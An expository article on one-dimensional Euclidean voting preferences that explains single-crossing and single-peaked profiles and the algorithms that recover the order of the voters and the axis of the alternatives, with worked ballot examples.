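# One-dimensional preferences: recovering the order of voters from ballots and narrowing the possible best outcomes

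## Ballots produced by positions on a line

Preferences are one-dimensional if the voters and the alternatives (candidates, tax rates, sites for a bus stop) can be placed on a line so that each voter ranks nearer alternatives above farther ones. The line may be physical, like a road, or figurative, like the left-right political spectrum. The model is standard in social choice theory, the study of how groups turn their members' preferences into a joint decision. Psychologists have used it since 1950 to work out the scale on which people judge a set of options. In most applications only the rankings are observed, and the line must be inferred from them.

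### From a position to a ballot

If alternative a lies to the left of alternative b, a voter at point x ranks a above b exactly when x is nearer to a, which means x lies to the left of their midpoint. A ballot is one voter's strict ranking of all the alternatives, so it shows which side of each pair's midpoint the voter is on. *Small One-Dimensional Euclidean Preference Profiles* (2018) states that a voter's ranking fits a set of positions if and only if the voter is on the correct side of every midpoint.

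If a is at 0, b at 4 and c at 10, the midpoints are 2 (for a and b), 5 (for a and c) and 7 (for b and c), and they divide the line into four stretches. Voters to the left of 2 rank a b c, those between 2 and 5 rank b a c, those between 5 and 7 rank b c a, and those beyond 7 rank c b a. The other two of the six possible rankings, a c b and c a b, both put b last. No voter can do that, because b lies between a and c, so one of them is always farther away than b.

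The number of different ballots that one arrangement can produce grows slowly with the number of alternatives. With m alternatives there are m(m − 1)/2 pairs, so the midpoints divide the line into at most m(m − 1)/2 + 1 stretches, each producing one ballot. Six alternatives give at most 16 different ballots, out of 720 possible rankings.

With four alternatives, the possible ballots depend on the distances between the alternatives as well as their order. If d is added to the example at 12, the midpoint of a and d is 6, to the left of the midpoint of b and c at 7, and a voter at 6.5 ranks b c d a. If d is at 16 instead, the midpoint of a and d is 8, the ballot b c d a is no longer possible, and voters between 7 and 8 rank c b a d. *Unimodal Social Preference Curves in Unidimensional Unfolding* (van Blokland-Vogelesang, 1993) shows that four alternatives in a fixed order allow only these two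 midpoint orders, which differ only in that one middle ballot. Five alternatives allow twelve. A ballot can therefore give some information about distances. If the order is a, b, c, d and somebody votes b c d a, the gap between a and b must be wider than the gap between c and d.

A voter exactly midway between two alternatives would be indifferent between them. The usual definition rules this out by requiring that the preferred alternative be strictly nearer. *Recognising Multidimensional Euclidean Preferences* (2016) explains that if such voters could break ties as they pleased, any set of rankings would fit in a plane, with every voter at the centre of a circle and every alternative on its rim. On a line, at most two alternatives can be equally far from a voter, so the problem is smaller, but the strict definition prevents it there too.

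### What the vote counter sees

A profile is the list of all ballots. An embedding assigns points on the line to voters and alternatives in a way that reproduces every ballot in the profile. A profile is 1-Euclidean if it has an embedding. An axis is the left-to-right order of the alternatives, without the distances.

The vote counter sees only the profile, not the positions, distances and midpoints, or the order in which the voters stand. Some of this information cannot be recovered even in principle. Shifting a whole embedding along the line, stretching it by a constant factor, or flipping it left to right leaves every ballot unchanged, so rankings alone cannot determine its location, scale or direction.

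Here is a profile of the kind a vote counter might receive, with seven voters and six alternatives, each ballot running from most to least preferred:

| Voter | Ballot |
|---|---|
| 1 | c d b e a f |
| 2 | d e c f b a |
| 3 | b c a d e f |
| 4 | e d f c b a |
| 5 | b a c d e f |
| 6 | d c e b a f |
| 7 | c b d a e f |

The numbers show only the order in which the ballots came in, and the letters are only names. All seven ballots differ, which is unsurprising even if they come from positions on a line, because such positions can produce up to 16 different ballots.

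The first step is to find out whether a profile of ballots has an embedding on a line. *Basic Measurement Theory*, an early formal treatment of the line model, concluded that there are apparently no simple necessary and sufficient conditions for this, though inspection usually settles the matter when there are few alternatives. Computer scientists have since found efficient tests. The next step is to recover the order of the voters and the order of the alternatives. Many fast methods for computing election winners work only if the order behind the ballots is already known, as Elkind, Lackner and Peters (2022) note in *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice*, a survey of the field.

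The last question is which alternative is best for the group. The total distance of an alternative, often called its social cost in the literature, is the sum of all voters' distances to it. If the alternatives are sites for a bus stop on a street, the total distance is the combined walk of everyone who lives there. An optimal alternative is one with the lowest total distance in the true, unseen embedding.

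Rankings may not determine the optimal alternative, even when there are only two. Suppose that two voters rank a above b and one ranks b above a, with a at 0 and b at 10. If the voters stand at 0, 0 and 6, the total distance is 6 for a and 24 for b. If they stand at 4, 4 and 10, the ballots are the same, but the total is 18 for a and 12 for b, because the two voters who prefer a are only slightly closer to it, while the third stands right at b. One can still ask which alternatives are optimal in at least one embedding that fits the ballots, and how much worse a wrong choice among them could be, which the literature measures as distortion.

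### Hotelling, Black and Coombs

Three lines of work led to this model, in economics, in the theory of committees and in psychology.

The oldest of these is in Hotelling's *Stability in Competition* (1929), which spreads buyers evenly along a line, such as "Main Street in a town or a transcontinental railroad", and places two sellers on it. Each buyer pays the seller's price plus a transport cost for every unit of distance, and buys where the total is lower. Buyers at one point between the shops are indifferent. With equal prices this point is the midpoint, as it is for a voter choosing between two alternatives, and a price difference shifts it. In Hotelling's numerical example the street is 35 units long and the shops stand at 4 and 34. The midpoint is 19, but the left-hand seller charges slightly more in equilibrium, so the dividing point is 18. Hotelling was studying competition between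 sellers, but Elkind and colleagues connect the paper with facility location, the problem of siting a single facility that everyone would like nearby. Total distance takes its meaning from that problem.

In 1948, the economist Duncan Black applied the line to voting. He imagined a committee choosing among motions that can be arranged along an axis so that each member's preferences are single-peaked, rising to one peak and falling away on both sides. Miller (2014) explains in *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting* that this condition is weaker than ranking motions by distance from the peak. A member prefers the closer of two motions on the same side of the peak, but may rank motions on opposite sides in either order. For example, a member whose ideal tax rate is 20% may prefer 40% to 10% and still have single-peaked preferences. The distance model rules this out if the positions are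 the rates themselves, since 10% is nearer to 20%. Every 1-Euclidean profile is therefore single-peaked, but some single-peaked profiles are not 1-Euclidean.

Black's theorem, that the motion preferred by the median member wins, is now standard in political science, but recognition came slowly. Kenneth Arrow treated the same restriction on preferences in a 1951 book that overshadowed Black's work. *Duncan Black and group decision-making* (Igersheim, 2025) reconstructs the resulting dispute over priority from archives.

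The psychologist Clyde Coombs, in a 1950 paper and a 1964 book, started with people's rankings of options and tried to recover the common scale behind them. This version of the problem is the closest to the vote counter's. Coombs called the technique unfolding, and Van Blokland-Vogelesang describes the picture behind the name. If the line is folded at one person's point so that the two halves lie on top of each other, the options appear in order of their distance from the fold, which is that person's ranking. For a person at 6 in the earlier example, b lands 2 units from the fold, c lands 4 and a lands 6. The researcher starts with many such folded lines, each folded at a different unknown point, and has to unfold them into the one line they share.

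### Majorities on a line

One kind of group choice needs no positions at all. A Condorcet winner is an alternative that a majority prefers to each other alternative. The name honours the Marquis de Condorcet, who argued in the eighteenth century that a voting rule should elect such an alternative whenever there is one. Condorcet also saw that there may be none. Three voters suffice:

| Voter | Ballot |
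|---|---|
| First | a b c |
| Second | b c a |
| Third | c a b |

Two of the three voters prefer a to b, two prefer b to c, and two prefer c to a. Whichever alternative the group picks, a majority prefers another.

These ballots cannot come from a line. Any three points on a line have one in the middle, and no voter ranks the middle one last, but here a, b and c each come last once. The same profile can arise in a plane if the alternatives are at the corners of a triangle and each voter stands near a different corner, slightly closer to their second choice than to their third. Elkind and colleagues show that positions in a space with one dimension fewer than the number of alternatives can produce any profile, so five dimensions are always enough for six alternatives. A line has only one dimension, so it rules out some profiles. The survey also cites several studies suggesting that cycles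 are rare in actual elections, but this does not prove that the voters stand on a line, since a profile can have a Condorcet winner without being 1-Euclidean.

When an odd number of voters stand on a line, the median voter's favourite alternative is always the Condorcet winner. The median voter is the middle one in order of position. Call this voter's favourite c, and compare it with an alternative a to its left. The median voter is nearer to c than to a, and so is to the right of the midpoint between them. Every voter to the right of the median voter is also to the right of that midpoint, and so also prefers c. Together with the median voter, they make up more than half of the voters. The same argument, using the voters on the left, shows that c beats any alternative to its right.

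The theorem concerns pairwise comparisons, and the shape of preferences alone doesn't guarantee that c will win an actual vote. Aldrich, in *Duncan Black*, lists the institutional conditions that anyone may propose any alternative at any time and that the committee always votes on pairs. Under these conditions, somebody will eventually propose c, which will then defeat every other alternative.

With an even number of voters there are two middle voters, and the favourite of either can tie but cannot lose. The same reasoning as before applies, except that the count on one side may reach only half the voters. For example, with a at 0, b at 4 and c at 10 as before, two voters at 3 have the ballot b a c and two at 8 have c b a. The middle voters' favourites, b and c, tie two against two, and neither loses to a. If both middle voters have the same favourite, it is a Condorcet winner.

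In the seven ballots above, alternative c beats a by six votes to one, b by five to two, d by four to three, e by five to two and f by six to one, so c is the Condorcet winner whether or not the voters stand on a line. If they do, the median voter must have c as their favourite. Only voters 1 and 7 rank c first, and identifying which of them is the median requires the order of the voters.

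## Recovering the order of the voters

Suppose that the seven ballots came from positions on a line. The midpoint between any two alternatives separates the voters who prefer the left one from those who prefer the right one. From left to right along the line, the voters' preference between the two alternatives therefore switches at most once, and it does not switch if all the voters are on the same side of the midpoint.

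A profile is single-crossing if its voters can be ordered so that, for each pair of alternatives, the preference switches at most once along the order. As Chen, Pruhs and Woeginger (2015) note in *The one-dimensional Euclidean domain*, the left-to-right order of the voters in any embedding is such an order, so every 1-Euclidean profile is single-crossing. However, some single-crossing profiles have no embedding. The definition doesn't involve positions or distances, so a vote counter can look for such an order using only the ballots.

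Economists also use the same condition without placing the alternatives on a line. Elkind and colleagues give the example of voting on income tax. If one voter prefers the higher of two tax rates, every poorer voter should prefer it too, because they gain at least as much from redistribution. So when voters are ordered by income, the preference between the two rates switches at most once.

### Counting disagreements

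The Kendall tau distance between two ballots is the number of pairs of alternatives that they rank in opposite order. Voter 1 (c d b e a f) and voter 2 (d e c f b a) disagree on c–d, c–e, b–e, b–f and a–f, so their distance is 5. Identical ballots have distance 0. With six alternatives, the largest possible distance is 15, which is the distance between a ballot and its reverse.

Checking every pair takes about m² steps for m alternatives, but a sorting method is faster. Suppose we number the alternatives in the order of voter 1's ballot, so that c is 1, d is 2, b is 3, e is 4, a is 5 and f is 6. Voter 2's ballot is then 2 4 1 6 3 5, and the distance is the number of pairs in which a larger number comes before a smaller one. Merge sort, a standard procedure, can count these pairs while sorting. It sorts the halves 2 4 1 and 6 3 5 separately, into 1 2 4 and 3 5 6, and finds two such pairs in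 each half. Then it merges the halves by repeatedly taking the smaller of the two leading numbers. When it takes 3 from the right half, 4 is still in the left half, so 4 and 3 form the fifth pair.

The count takes O(m log m) time for m alternatives, so the number of steps grows at most in proportion to m log m. For 1,000 alternatives, there are 499,500 pairs, while m log m (to base 2) is about 10,000.

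The distance is useful here because it adds up along a single-crossing order. Take three ballots u, v and w, and write K(u, v) for the distance between u and v. On any one pair of alternatives at least two of the three ballots agree, because there are only two ways to rank a pair. If v is alone against u and w, the pair adds one to K(u, v), one to K(v, w) and nothing to K(u, w). If u or w is alone, the pair adds one to K(u, w) and one to just one of the other two distances. Summing over all pairs gives

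K(u, v) + K(v, w) = K(u, w) + 2 × (number of pairs on which v is alone).

The left side is therefore never smaller than K(u, w), and equals it exactly when v is never alone. If v stands between u and w in a single-crossing order, v can't be alone on any pair, because the preference would have to switch before v and switch back after v. The distances from u to v and from v to w then add up to the distance from u to w. The distance from any given voter also grows in both directions along the order, except across identical ballots.

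### Sorting the voters

Elkind and colleagues use this additivity in an algorithm that finds the order of n voters in O(nm log m) time. It speeds up a procedure by Doignon and Falmagne (1994), who worked on Coombs's unfolding problem and called the single-crossing condition "straightness". The algorithm has five steps.

1. Take voter 1 and the first voter whose ballot differs from voter 1's as references. If there is no such voter, all ballots are identical and any order will do.
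2. Compute every other voter's distance to both references.
3. Give each voter a signed score. Its size is the distance to voter 1, and its sign shows on which side of voter 1 the voter belongs.
4. Sort the voters by score.
5. Check that the distances between neighbours in the sorted order add up.

In the example, voters 1 and 2 differ, with a distance of 5 between them, and serve as references. Since the line has no given direction, the algorithm puts voter 2 to the right of voter 1. Any other voter is then to the left of both, between them, or to the right of both. For any three voters in a single-crossing order, the distance between the outer two is the sum of the other two distances, so the algorithm can find the middle voter by checking which distance is the sum.

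| Voter | Distance to voter 1 | Distance to voter 2 | Sum that holds | Place | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 | | reference | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 0 | | reference | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 9 | 9 = 4 + 5 | left of voter 1 | −4 |
| 4 | 7 | 2 | 7 = 5 + 2 | right of voter 2 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 10 = 5 + 5 | left of voter 1 | −5 |
| 6 | 2 | 3 | 5 = 2 + 3 | between them | 2 |
| 7 | 2 | 7 | 7 = 2 + 5 | left of voter 1 | −2 |

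If none of the three sums holds for some voter, no single-crossing order can put any of the three voters between the other two, so the algorithm stops and reports that the profile is not single-crossing. Two sums can hold at once only if two of the three ballots are identical, and the score is then the same whichever sum the algorithm uses.

Sorting the voters by score, from −5 to 7, gives the order 5, 3, 7, 1, 6, 2, 4. The table below shows the ballots in this order, with the pairs on which each voter disagrees with the previous one.

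| Voter | Ballot | Pairs that switch | Distance from voter 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | b a c d e f | | 0 |
| 3 | b c a d e f | a–c | 1 |
| 7 | c b d a e f | b–c, a–d | 3 |
| 1 | c d b e a f | b–d, a–e | 5 |
| 6 | d c e b a f | c–d, b–e | 7 |
| 2 | d e c f b a | c–e, b–f, a–f | 10 |
| 4 | e d f c b a | d–e, c–f | 12 |

Twelve of the fifteen pairs switch once. The other three, a–b, d–f and e–f, never switch, because all seven voters agree on them.

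The last step of the algorithm confirms this without listing any pairs. For each voter after the first, it adds the voter's distances from the first voter and from the next voter, and checks whether the sum equals the next voter's distance from the first. Here voter 2 is at distance 10 from voter 5 and distance 2 from voter 4, and the sum matches the distance of 12 between voters 5 and 4. When the sum matches, the next voter also disagrees with the first on every pair where the current voter does. If all the sums match, every voter who disagrees with the first on a pair is followed only by voters who also disagree with the first on that pair.

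The check is necessary because the scores compare each voter with only two references, so two voters may each be consistent with the references but not with each other.

If the profile is single-crossing, the algorithm always finds the order. Suppose voter 2 is to the right of voter 1 in a single-crossing order. Distances add up along the order, so the sum that holds for each remaining voter gives the correct side of voter 1. The distance to voter 1 grows in both directions, so sorting by signed distance reproduces the order, with ties only between identical ballots.

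Computing the distances takes O(nm log m) time, and sorting the voters does not increase this bound. When there are fewer voters than alternatives, ordinary sorting is fast enough. Otherwise, the algorithm can sort the voters into numbered bins, because the scores are whole numbers between −m² and m².

Voter 1 is fourth of the seven and therefore the median voter. Elkind and colleagues credit Rothstein (1991) with the theorem that, in a single-crossing profile with an odd number of voters, the median voter's ballot agrees with the majority on every pair of alternatives. If the median voter prefers x to y, so does everyone on at least one side, because otherwise the preference would switch twice. That side and the median voter together make a majority. Voter 1's ballot, c d b e a f, fits the theorem. It ranks the Condorcet winner c first, and d beats b, b beats e and e beats a, each by four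 votes to three, while a beats f by five to two.

### Why there is only one order

A single-crossing profile has only one single-crossing order, up to reversal and swaps of voters with identical ballots.

To prove this, suppose first that all ballots are different, and let p₁, p₂, …, pₙ be the voters in one single-crossing order. Any two neighbours pᵢ and pᵢ₊₁ disagree on some pair x–y. The preference on x–y switches between these two voters and nowhere else, so p₁, …, pᵢ all rank the pair one way and the rest rank it the other way.

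Now take any other single-crossing order of the same voters. The preference on x–y switches only once there too, so the group p₁, …, pᵢ must be together at one end. This holds for every i from 1 to n − 1. So p₁ is at an end, and we can reverse the order if necessary to put p₁ first. The group p₁, p₂ is also at one end and includes the first voter, so p₂ is second. By the same argument p₃ is third, and so on up to pₙ₋₁. This leaves the last place for pₙ, so the two orders are the same.

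Voters with identical ballots must be next to each other in the order. Anyone between them with a different ballot would disagree with them on some pair, so the preference on that pair would switch twice. In the proof above, each group of identical ballots can therefore count as a single voter, and the voters within a group can be in any order.

Of the 5,040 ways to arrange the seven voters in the example, only two are single-crossing: 5, 3, 7, 1, 6, 2, 4 and its reverse. Every embedding of the ballots, including the true one if there is one, must place the voters in one of these two orders. In *Recognizing 1-Euclidean Preferences*, Elkind and Faliszewski start from such an order to test whether an embedding exists.

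The same reasoning limits how many different ballots a single-crossing profile can contain. Between neighbouring voters with different ballots, at least one pair of alternatives must switch, and no pair switches more than once. With m alternatives there are m(m − 1)/2 pairs, so there are at most m(m − 1)/2 + 1 different ballots. Midpoints can divide a line into at most the same number of stretches, but this argument does not use positions. For ten alternatives the limit is 46, out of more than 3.6 million possible rankings, so a profile with 47 different ballots cannot be single-crossing.

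Some profiles reach the limit. Bredereck, Chen and Woeginger (2013), in *A characterization of the single-crossing domain*, build them by starting with any ballot and repeatedly swapping two neighbouring alternatives, never undoing a swap, until the ballot is reversed. With three alternatives, this can give the ballots a b c, b a c, b c a and c b a. One can produce every single-crossing profile by stopping early or skipping some of the ballots.

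### Patterns that rule out an order

When a profile is not single-crossing, the ballots of a few voters are always enough to prove it. Bredereck and colleagues found that every such profile contains at least one of two patterns.

One pattern involves three voters, each of whom is alone against the other two on some pair of alternatives. None of them can stand between the other two, so the three cannot be put in order. The Condorcet cycle a b c, b c a, c a b is an example. The voter with a b c is alone on a–c, the one with b c a on a–b, and the one with c a b on b–c. All three distances are 2, so none is the sum of the other two, and the sorting algorithm would stop at its third step. Whenever it stops there, the two references and the voter it was scoring form this pattern.

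The other pattern needs four voters and two pairs of alternatives, with the voters holding all four possible combinations of preferences on the two pairs. Bredereck and colleagues give this example:

| Voter | Ballot |
|---|---|
| A | a b c d |
| B | a b d c |
| C | b a c d |
| D | b a d c |

For the preference on a–b to switch only once, A must stand next to B, and C next to D. For c–d, A must stand next to C, and B next to D. This requires four pairs of neighbours, but four voters in a row have only three, so these voters have no single-crossing order. Any three of them do have one, so checking three ballots at a time would not reveal the problem. Four voters standing where the midpoints of a–b and c–d coincide could cast exactly these ballots if they broke their ties differently.

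This pattern also shows why the sorting algorithm needs its final check. With A and B as references, C gets a score of −1 and D gets 2, which suggests the order C, A, B, D. Both scores are valid, but in that order the distance between C and D should be 3, because C is at distance 2 from B and B is at distance 1 from D. The actual distance is 1. The preference on a–b also switches twice, once between C and A and again between B and D.

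The pattern can be harder to see in a larger profile. Suppose that an eighth voter joins the seven and votes c d e f b a. This voter is at distance 3 from voter 1 and 2 from voter 2, and so appears to belong between them with a score of 3, just after voter 6. But voter 6 prefers d to c and b to f, while the eighth voter prefers c to d and f to b. On a line, voter 6 would be past the midpoint of c and d but not that of b and f, and the eighth voter would be past the midpoint of b and f but not that of c and d. Voters 1 and 2 supply the other two combinations, which completes the pattern. The final check also fails, since voter 6 is at distance 7 from voter 5 and the eighth voter is 3 further on, but the eighth voter is at distance 8 from voter 5 rather than 10.

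Bredereck and colleagues prove that no other patterns are needed by describing a way to build the order that can fail only if one of the two patterns is present. The method starts with all voters in one group and goes through the pairs of alternatives one by one, splitting groups where voters disagree and keeping the groups in a row. At every stage, for each boundary between neighbouring groups, there is an earlier pair for which everyone to the left prefers one alternative and everyone to the right prefers the other.

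Suppose the next pair is x–y. If two groups each contain voters who prefer x and voters who prefer y, then four of these voters, together with the earlier pair that separates the two groups, form the four-voter pattern. If voters from three successive groups prefer x, then y, then x, only the middle voter prefers y. One earlier pair separates the left voter from the other two, and another separates the right voter from the other two, so the three voters form the three-voter pattern. If neither pattern occurs, the preference on x–y changes at just one place in the row. If this place is inside a group, the method splits the group there. After the last pair, each group contains only identical ballots, and the row is a single-crossing order.

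Taking the pairs alphabetically, a–b does not split the seven voters, since they all prefer b. Then a–c separates voter 5 from the rest, a–d separates voter 3, a–e separates voter 7, and a–f divides the remaining four into 1 and 6 and 2 and 4. Finally, b–e splits 1 from 6, and c–f splits 2 from 4. The resulting order is again 5, 3, 7, 1, 6, 2, 4.

### Other ways to find the order

The simplest alternative to the sorting algorithm tries each voter in turn as the left end, sorts all the others by their distance from that voter, and checks whether the resulting order is single-crossing. It repeats these steps up to n times. Elkind and colleagues describe this method as similar to one that Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko proposed in *Clone Structures in Voters' Preferences* (2011).

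One can also find a voter at one end without guessing. Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting*, observe that the ballot farthest from any given ballot must belong to such a voter, because distances grow in both directions. One can therefore pick any voter, find the ballot farthest from that voter's, and sort everyone by distance from it. In the example, voter 4 is farthest from voter 1, at distance 7. The distances from voter 4 are 2 for voter 2, 5 for voter 6, 7 for voter 1, 9 for voter 7, 11 for voter 3 and 12 for voter 5, which gives the same order in reverse. The method then checks neighbouring distances as before. It takes O(nm√log m) time with the fastest known way of computing Kendall tau distances.

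Another approach turns the ballots into a table of zeros and ones, with a column for each voter and a row for each ordered pair of alternatives. The row for "c over b" has a 1 for every voter who prefers c to b. In the original order of the voters, this row is 1 1 0 1 0 1 1. Rearranging the columns so that the ones in every row are next to each other is called the consecutive ones problem. In the order 5, 3, 7, 1, 6, 2, 4, the row becomes 0 0 1 1 1 1 1. The row for "b over c" has the ones and zeros swapped, so the zeros must be consecutive too, and the preference can switch only once along the order. General methods for this problem take time proportional to the size of the table, but Baharav and colleagues call them complicated and report that most available implementations fail on some edge cases.

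The methods also differ in what they give the vote counter when there is no order:

| Method | Time | Result when the profile is not single-crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Signed scores | O(nm log m) | "No" |
| Farthest ballot | O(nm√log m) | "No" |
| Guessing the left end | O(n²m log m) | "No" |
| Consecutive ones | O(nm²) | "No" |
| Splitting groups | O(nm²) | One of the two forbidden patterns |

A bare "no" is hard to verify by hand, but anyone can check a forbidden pattern of three or four ballots. Baharav and colleagues show how to find such a pattern using any fast test, without losing its speed. The counter divides the alternatives into seven groups. Since a forbidden pattern involves at most six alternatives, at least one group contains none of them. The counter reruns the test with one group left out at a time until the answer is still "no", then discards that group and repeats the procedure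 on what is left. The same is then done with the voters. Each round shrinks the profile by about a seventh, so all the rounds together take only a constant multiple of the time of the first.

Reading all the ballots takes nm steps. In 2022, Elkind and colleagues listed as an open problem whether a test can run in O(nm) time. The farthest-ballot method is slower than O(nm) by only a factor of √log m.

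## Recovering the order of the alternatives

Sorting by Kendall tau distance gives the order of the voters, which is unique up to reversal. The alternatives also have an order on the line, but several orders may fit the same ballots, and some of these do not come from any embedding.

### Single-peaked profiles

A profile is single-peaked, as Black defined it, if the alternatives can be placed along one axis so that every voter's ranking falls steadily in both directions from their favourite. Knoblauch (2008), in *Recognizing One-Dimensional Euclidean Preference Profiles*, illustrates this with homes and amenities, such as a gym and a grocery store, along a road. In a single-peaked order, no homeowner has to drive past an amenity they use less often to reach one they use more often.

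There are two other ways to state the condition, and Elkind and colleagues prove that both are equivalent to it:

- For every number k, the voter's top k alternatives are next to each other on the axis.
- The ranking has no valley. A valley is an alternative that lies between two others on the axis although the voter prefers both of them to it.

On a line, a voter's top k alternatives are the ones within a certain distance of the voter, so no other alternative can lie between any two of them. The left-to-right order of the alternatives in any embedding is therefore a single-peaked axis, which is why every 1-Euclidean profile is single-peaked. In the earlier example with a at 0, b at 4, c at 10 and d at 12, the voter at 6.5 has the ballot b c d a. The top two are the alternatives within 3.5 of this voter, and the top three are those within 5.5.

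The absence of valleys is easier to check by hand, because only sets of three neighbouring alternatives on the axis need checking. If a ranking never places the middle alternative below both of the others, it can only rise to a single peak and then fall. With six alternatives, each ballot needs four checks.

A given axis fits 2^(m−1) different ballots. The last place must go to one of the two ends of the axis, the second-to-last place to one of the two ends of what remains, and so on, so there are two choices for every place but the first. With six alternatives, that makes 32 ballots, twice the maximum for one arrangement of points on the line.

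A single-peaked profile need not be single-crossing, and a single-crossing profile need not be single-peaked, so the vote counter has to test for both. The ballots a b c, c a b and c b a are single-crossing in that order. But each alternative comes last once, so on any axis some voter ranks the middle alternative last, and the profile is not single-peaked. The ballots a b c d, b c d a and c b a d are single-peaked on the axis a b c d, but the distances between them are 3, 3 and 2, so none of the three voters can stand between the other two, and the profile is not single-crossing. The majority's ranking in this second profile is b c a d, which nobody cast, so Rothstein's theorem does not extend to single-peaked profiles.

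### Building the axis from the outside in

An alternative that any voter ranks last must be at one end of the axis, because anywhere else that voter's preference would fall and then rise again. The standard algorithm uses this to fill the axis from both ends towards the middle. In each round, it collects every alternative that at least one voter ranks last among those not yet placed.

- If there are three or more, the profile is not single-peaked, since an axis has only two ends.
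- If there are two, they go on opposite sides, in the outermost free places.
- If there is only one, it goes in the outermost free place on one side.

The ballots may also determine which side an alternative x has to go on. Let y be the alternative that the algorithm last placed on the left. If some voter prefers both y and another unplaced alternative to x, then x can't go next to y. The other unplaced alternative would end up to the right of x, making x a valley between two alternatives that the voter prefers. The same rule applies on the right. The algorithm reports that there is no axis if the rule bars x from both sides or bars two alternatives from the same side. If the rule leaves the choice open, x can go on either side.

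On the seven example ballots, the algorithm needs three rounds:

| Round | Last among the unplaced | Ballots that decide the sides | Axis so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a (voters 2, 4), f (the others) | none, since the axis has no direction yet | a … f |
| 2 | b (voters 2, 4, 6), e (the others) | voter 2 prefers d and f to b; voter 5 prefers a and b to e | a b … e f |
| 3 | c (voters 2, 4, 6), d (the others) | voter 2 prefers d and e to c; voter 3 prefers b and c to d | a b c d e f |

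In the second round, voter 2's ballot rules out placing b next to f, so b goes next to a. Voter 5's ballot rules out placing e next to a, so e goes next to f. The third round works the same way and gives the axis a b c d e f.

Any axis that the algorithm returns is correct. When it places x next to y, the neighbour of x on the other side will be an alternative that is still unplaced, so by the rule no voter prefers both neighbours to x. The only exception is the last alternative placed, since both its neighbours were placed in earlier rounds. But every voter ranks one of these neighbours below everything left unplaced after the previous round, so the last alternative is not a valley either.

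A "no" answer is also correct. The ballots force every placement except where the rule leaves the choice open. When it does, every voter prefers all the unplaced alternatives to all the placed ones, so reversing the order of the unplaced alternatives turns a valid axis with one choice into a valid axis with the other. Neither choice can therefore cause a later failure.

The ballots a b c d and d b c a show that the algorithm can fail even when only two alternatives come last. In the first round, a and d go to the ends. Of the remaining two, both voters rank c last, so c must go next to a or d. It can't go next to a because the first voter prefers both a and b to c, and it can't go next to d because the second voter prefers both d and b to c. Knoblauch cites a theorem of Ballester and Haeringer (2007) that every profile without an axis contains one of two patterns. In one, three voters each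 rank a different one of the same three alternatives last among the three. In the other, two voters rank three alternatives in opposite orders but both prefer some fourth alternative to the middle one. The two ballots above contain the second pattern, since they rank a, c and d in opposite orders and both rank b above c. As with the voters' order, the ballots of a few voters are enough to prove that no axis exists.

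The algorithm takes O(nm) time for n voters and m alternatives. In each ballot, it keeps a marker at the lowest unplaced alternative, and this marker only moves up. It also keeps a table of each alternative's position in each ballot, so it can compare two alternatives in a ballot in one step. Each round takes a fixed number of steps per voter, and there are at most m rounds. No other method can be much faster, since reading the ballots alone takes time proportional to nm.

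Bartholdi and Trick gave the first efficient test in 1986, by reducing the question to the consecutive ones problem. This time the columns of the table are the alternatives, and there is a row for every voter and every k, with ones for the voter's top k alternatives. Voter 1's top three are c, d and b, so with the columns in alphabetical order the row for k = 3 is 0 1 1 1 0 0. Any column order that makes the ones consecutive in every row is a single-peaked axis. The table has nm rows and m columns, so this method takes O(nm²) time. Doignon and Falmagne, who call the single-peaked condition "unimodality", reduced the time to O(nm + m²) in 1994, and Escoffier, Lang and Öztürk, in *Single-peaked consistency and its complexity*, reached O(nm) in 2008. The algorithm above is Elkind and colleagues' simplified version of these two. The older reduction is still useful when voters may rank alternatives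 as equal. *Incomplete Preferences in Single-Peaked Electorates* uses it to solve that case in O(nm²) time.

### All the axes of a profile

The algorithm returns one axis, but there may be others. Finding them requires the common prefixes of the profile, which are the sets of alternatives that every voter ranks above all the others. The set of all alternatives also counts as a common prefix.

Reversing the part of an axis that a common prefix occupies always gives another single-peaked axis. Any voter's top k alternatives either all lie within the common prefix or include all of it. If they lie within it, they are still next to each other after the reversal, and if they include all of it, together they occupy the same places as before.

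Doignon and Falmagne proved that these reversals give every axis. We can start from any axis, go through the common prefixes from smallest to largest, and choose whether to reverse each one. This gives every axis because the outside-in algorithm has a choice only when the unplaced alternatives form a common prefix. Each common prefix with at least two alternatives therefore doubles the number of axes.

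Elkind and colleagues illustrate this with three ballots on nine alternatives, c d b e f g a h i, d c b e a f g i h and c d e b a f g h i. These have the axis h g f b c d e a i. The common prefixes are {c, d}, {b, c, d, e}, {a, b, c, d, e, f, g} and the full set, and brackets show them on the axis:

(h (g f (b (c d) e) a) i)

Reversing the contents of each pair of brackets independently gives 2⁴ = 16 axes. A single ballot of m alternatives has a common prefix of every size, so it has 2^(m−1) axes.

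The seven example ballots have only one common prefix, the full set. Any common prefix must contain every voter's favourite, so it must contain b, c, d and e. It must also contain a, because voter 5 prefers a to e, and f, because voter 4 prefers f to b. The only axes are therefore a b c d e f and its reverse.

### Axes that no embedding can have

Some single-peaked axes do not match the order of the alternatives in any embedding. Elkind and colleagues give an example with two voters, whose ballots are b c a d and c b d a. The common prefixes are {b, c} and the full set, so the single-peaked axes are a b c d, a c b d and their reverses.

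The axis a b c d has an embedding with a at −4, b at −1, c at 1, d at 4 and each voter at their favourite. The voter at −1 is at distance 0 from b, 2 from c, 3 from a and 5 from d. The voter at 1 is at distance 0 from c, 2 from b, 3 from d and 5 from a.

No order of the voters is consistent with the axis a c b d. The first voter prefers b to c, and the second prefers c to b. Since c is to the left of b, the first voter must be to the right of the second. But the first voter prefers a to d, and the second prefers d to a, so the first voter must also be to the left of the second.

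Choosing the wrong axis would make the vote counter reject a profile that does come from a line. *Small One-Dimensional Euclidean Preference Profiles* proves that a profile of two voters is 1-Euclidean whenever it is single-peaked, so with two voters only a wrong axis can cause this error. The wrong axes can outnumber the right ones. If two voters rank ten pairs of alternatives in the same order but disagree within every pair, there are ten common prefixes and hence 1,024 axes. Only two of these axes, which are mirror images, put the first voter's preferred alternative on the same side in all ten pairs.

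A single-peaked axis is compatible if the profile stays single-crossing when the axis is added as the first ballot and its reverse as the last. The left-to-right order of the alternatives in an embedding is always compatible. If we add one voter to the left of all the voters and alternatives and another to the right, the first ranks the alternatives from left to right and the second ranks them in reverse. The enlarged profile still comes from a line, so it is single-crossing.

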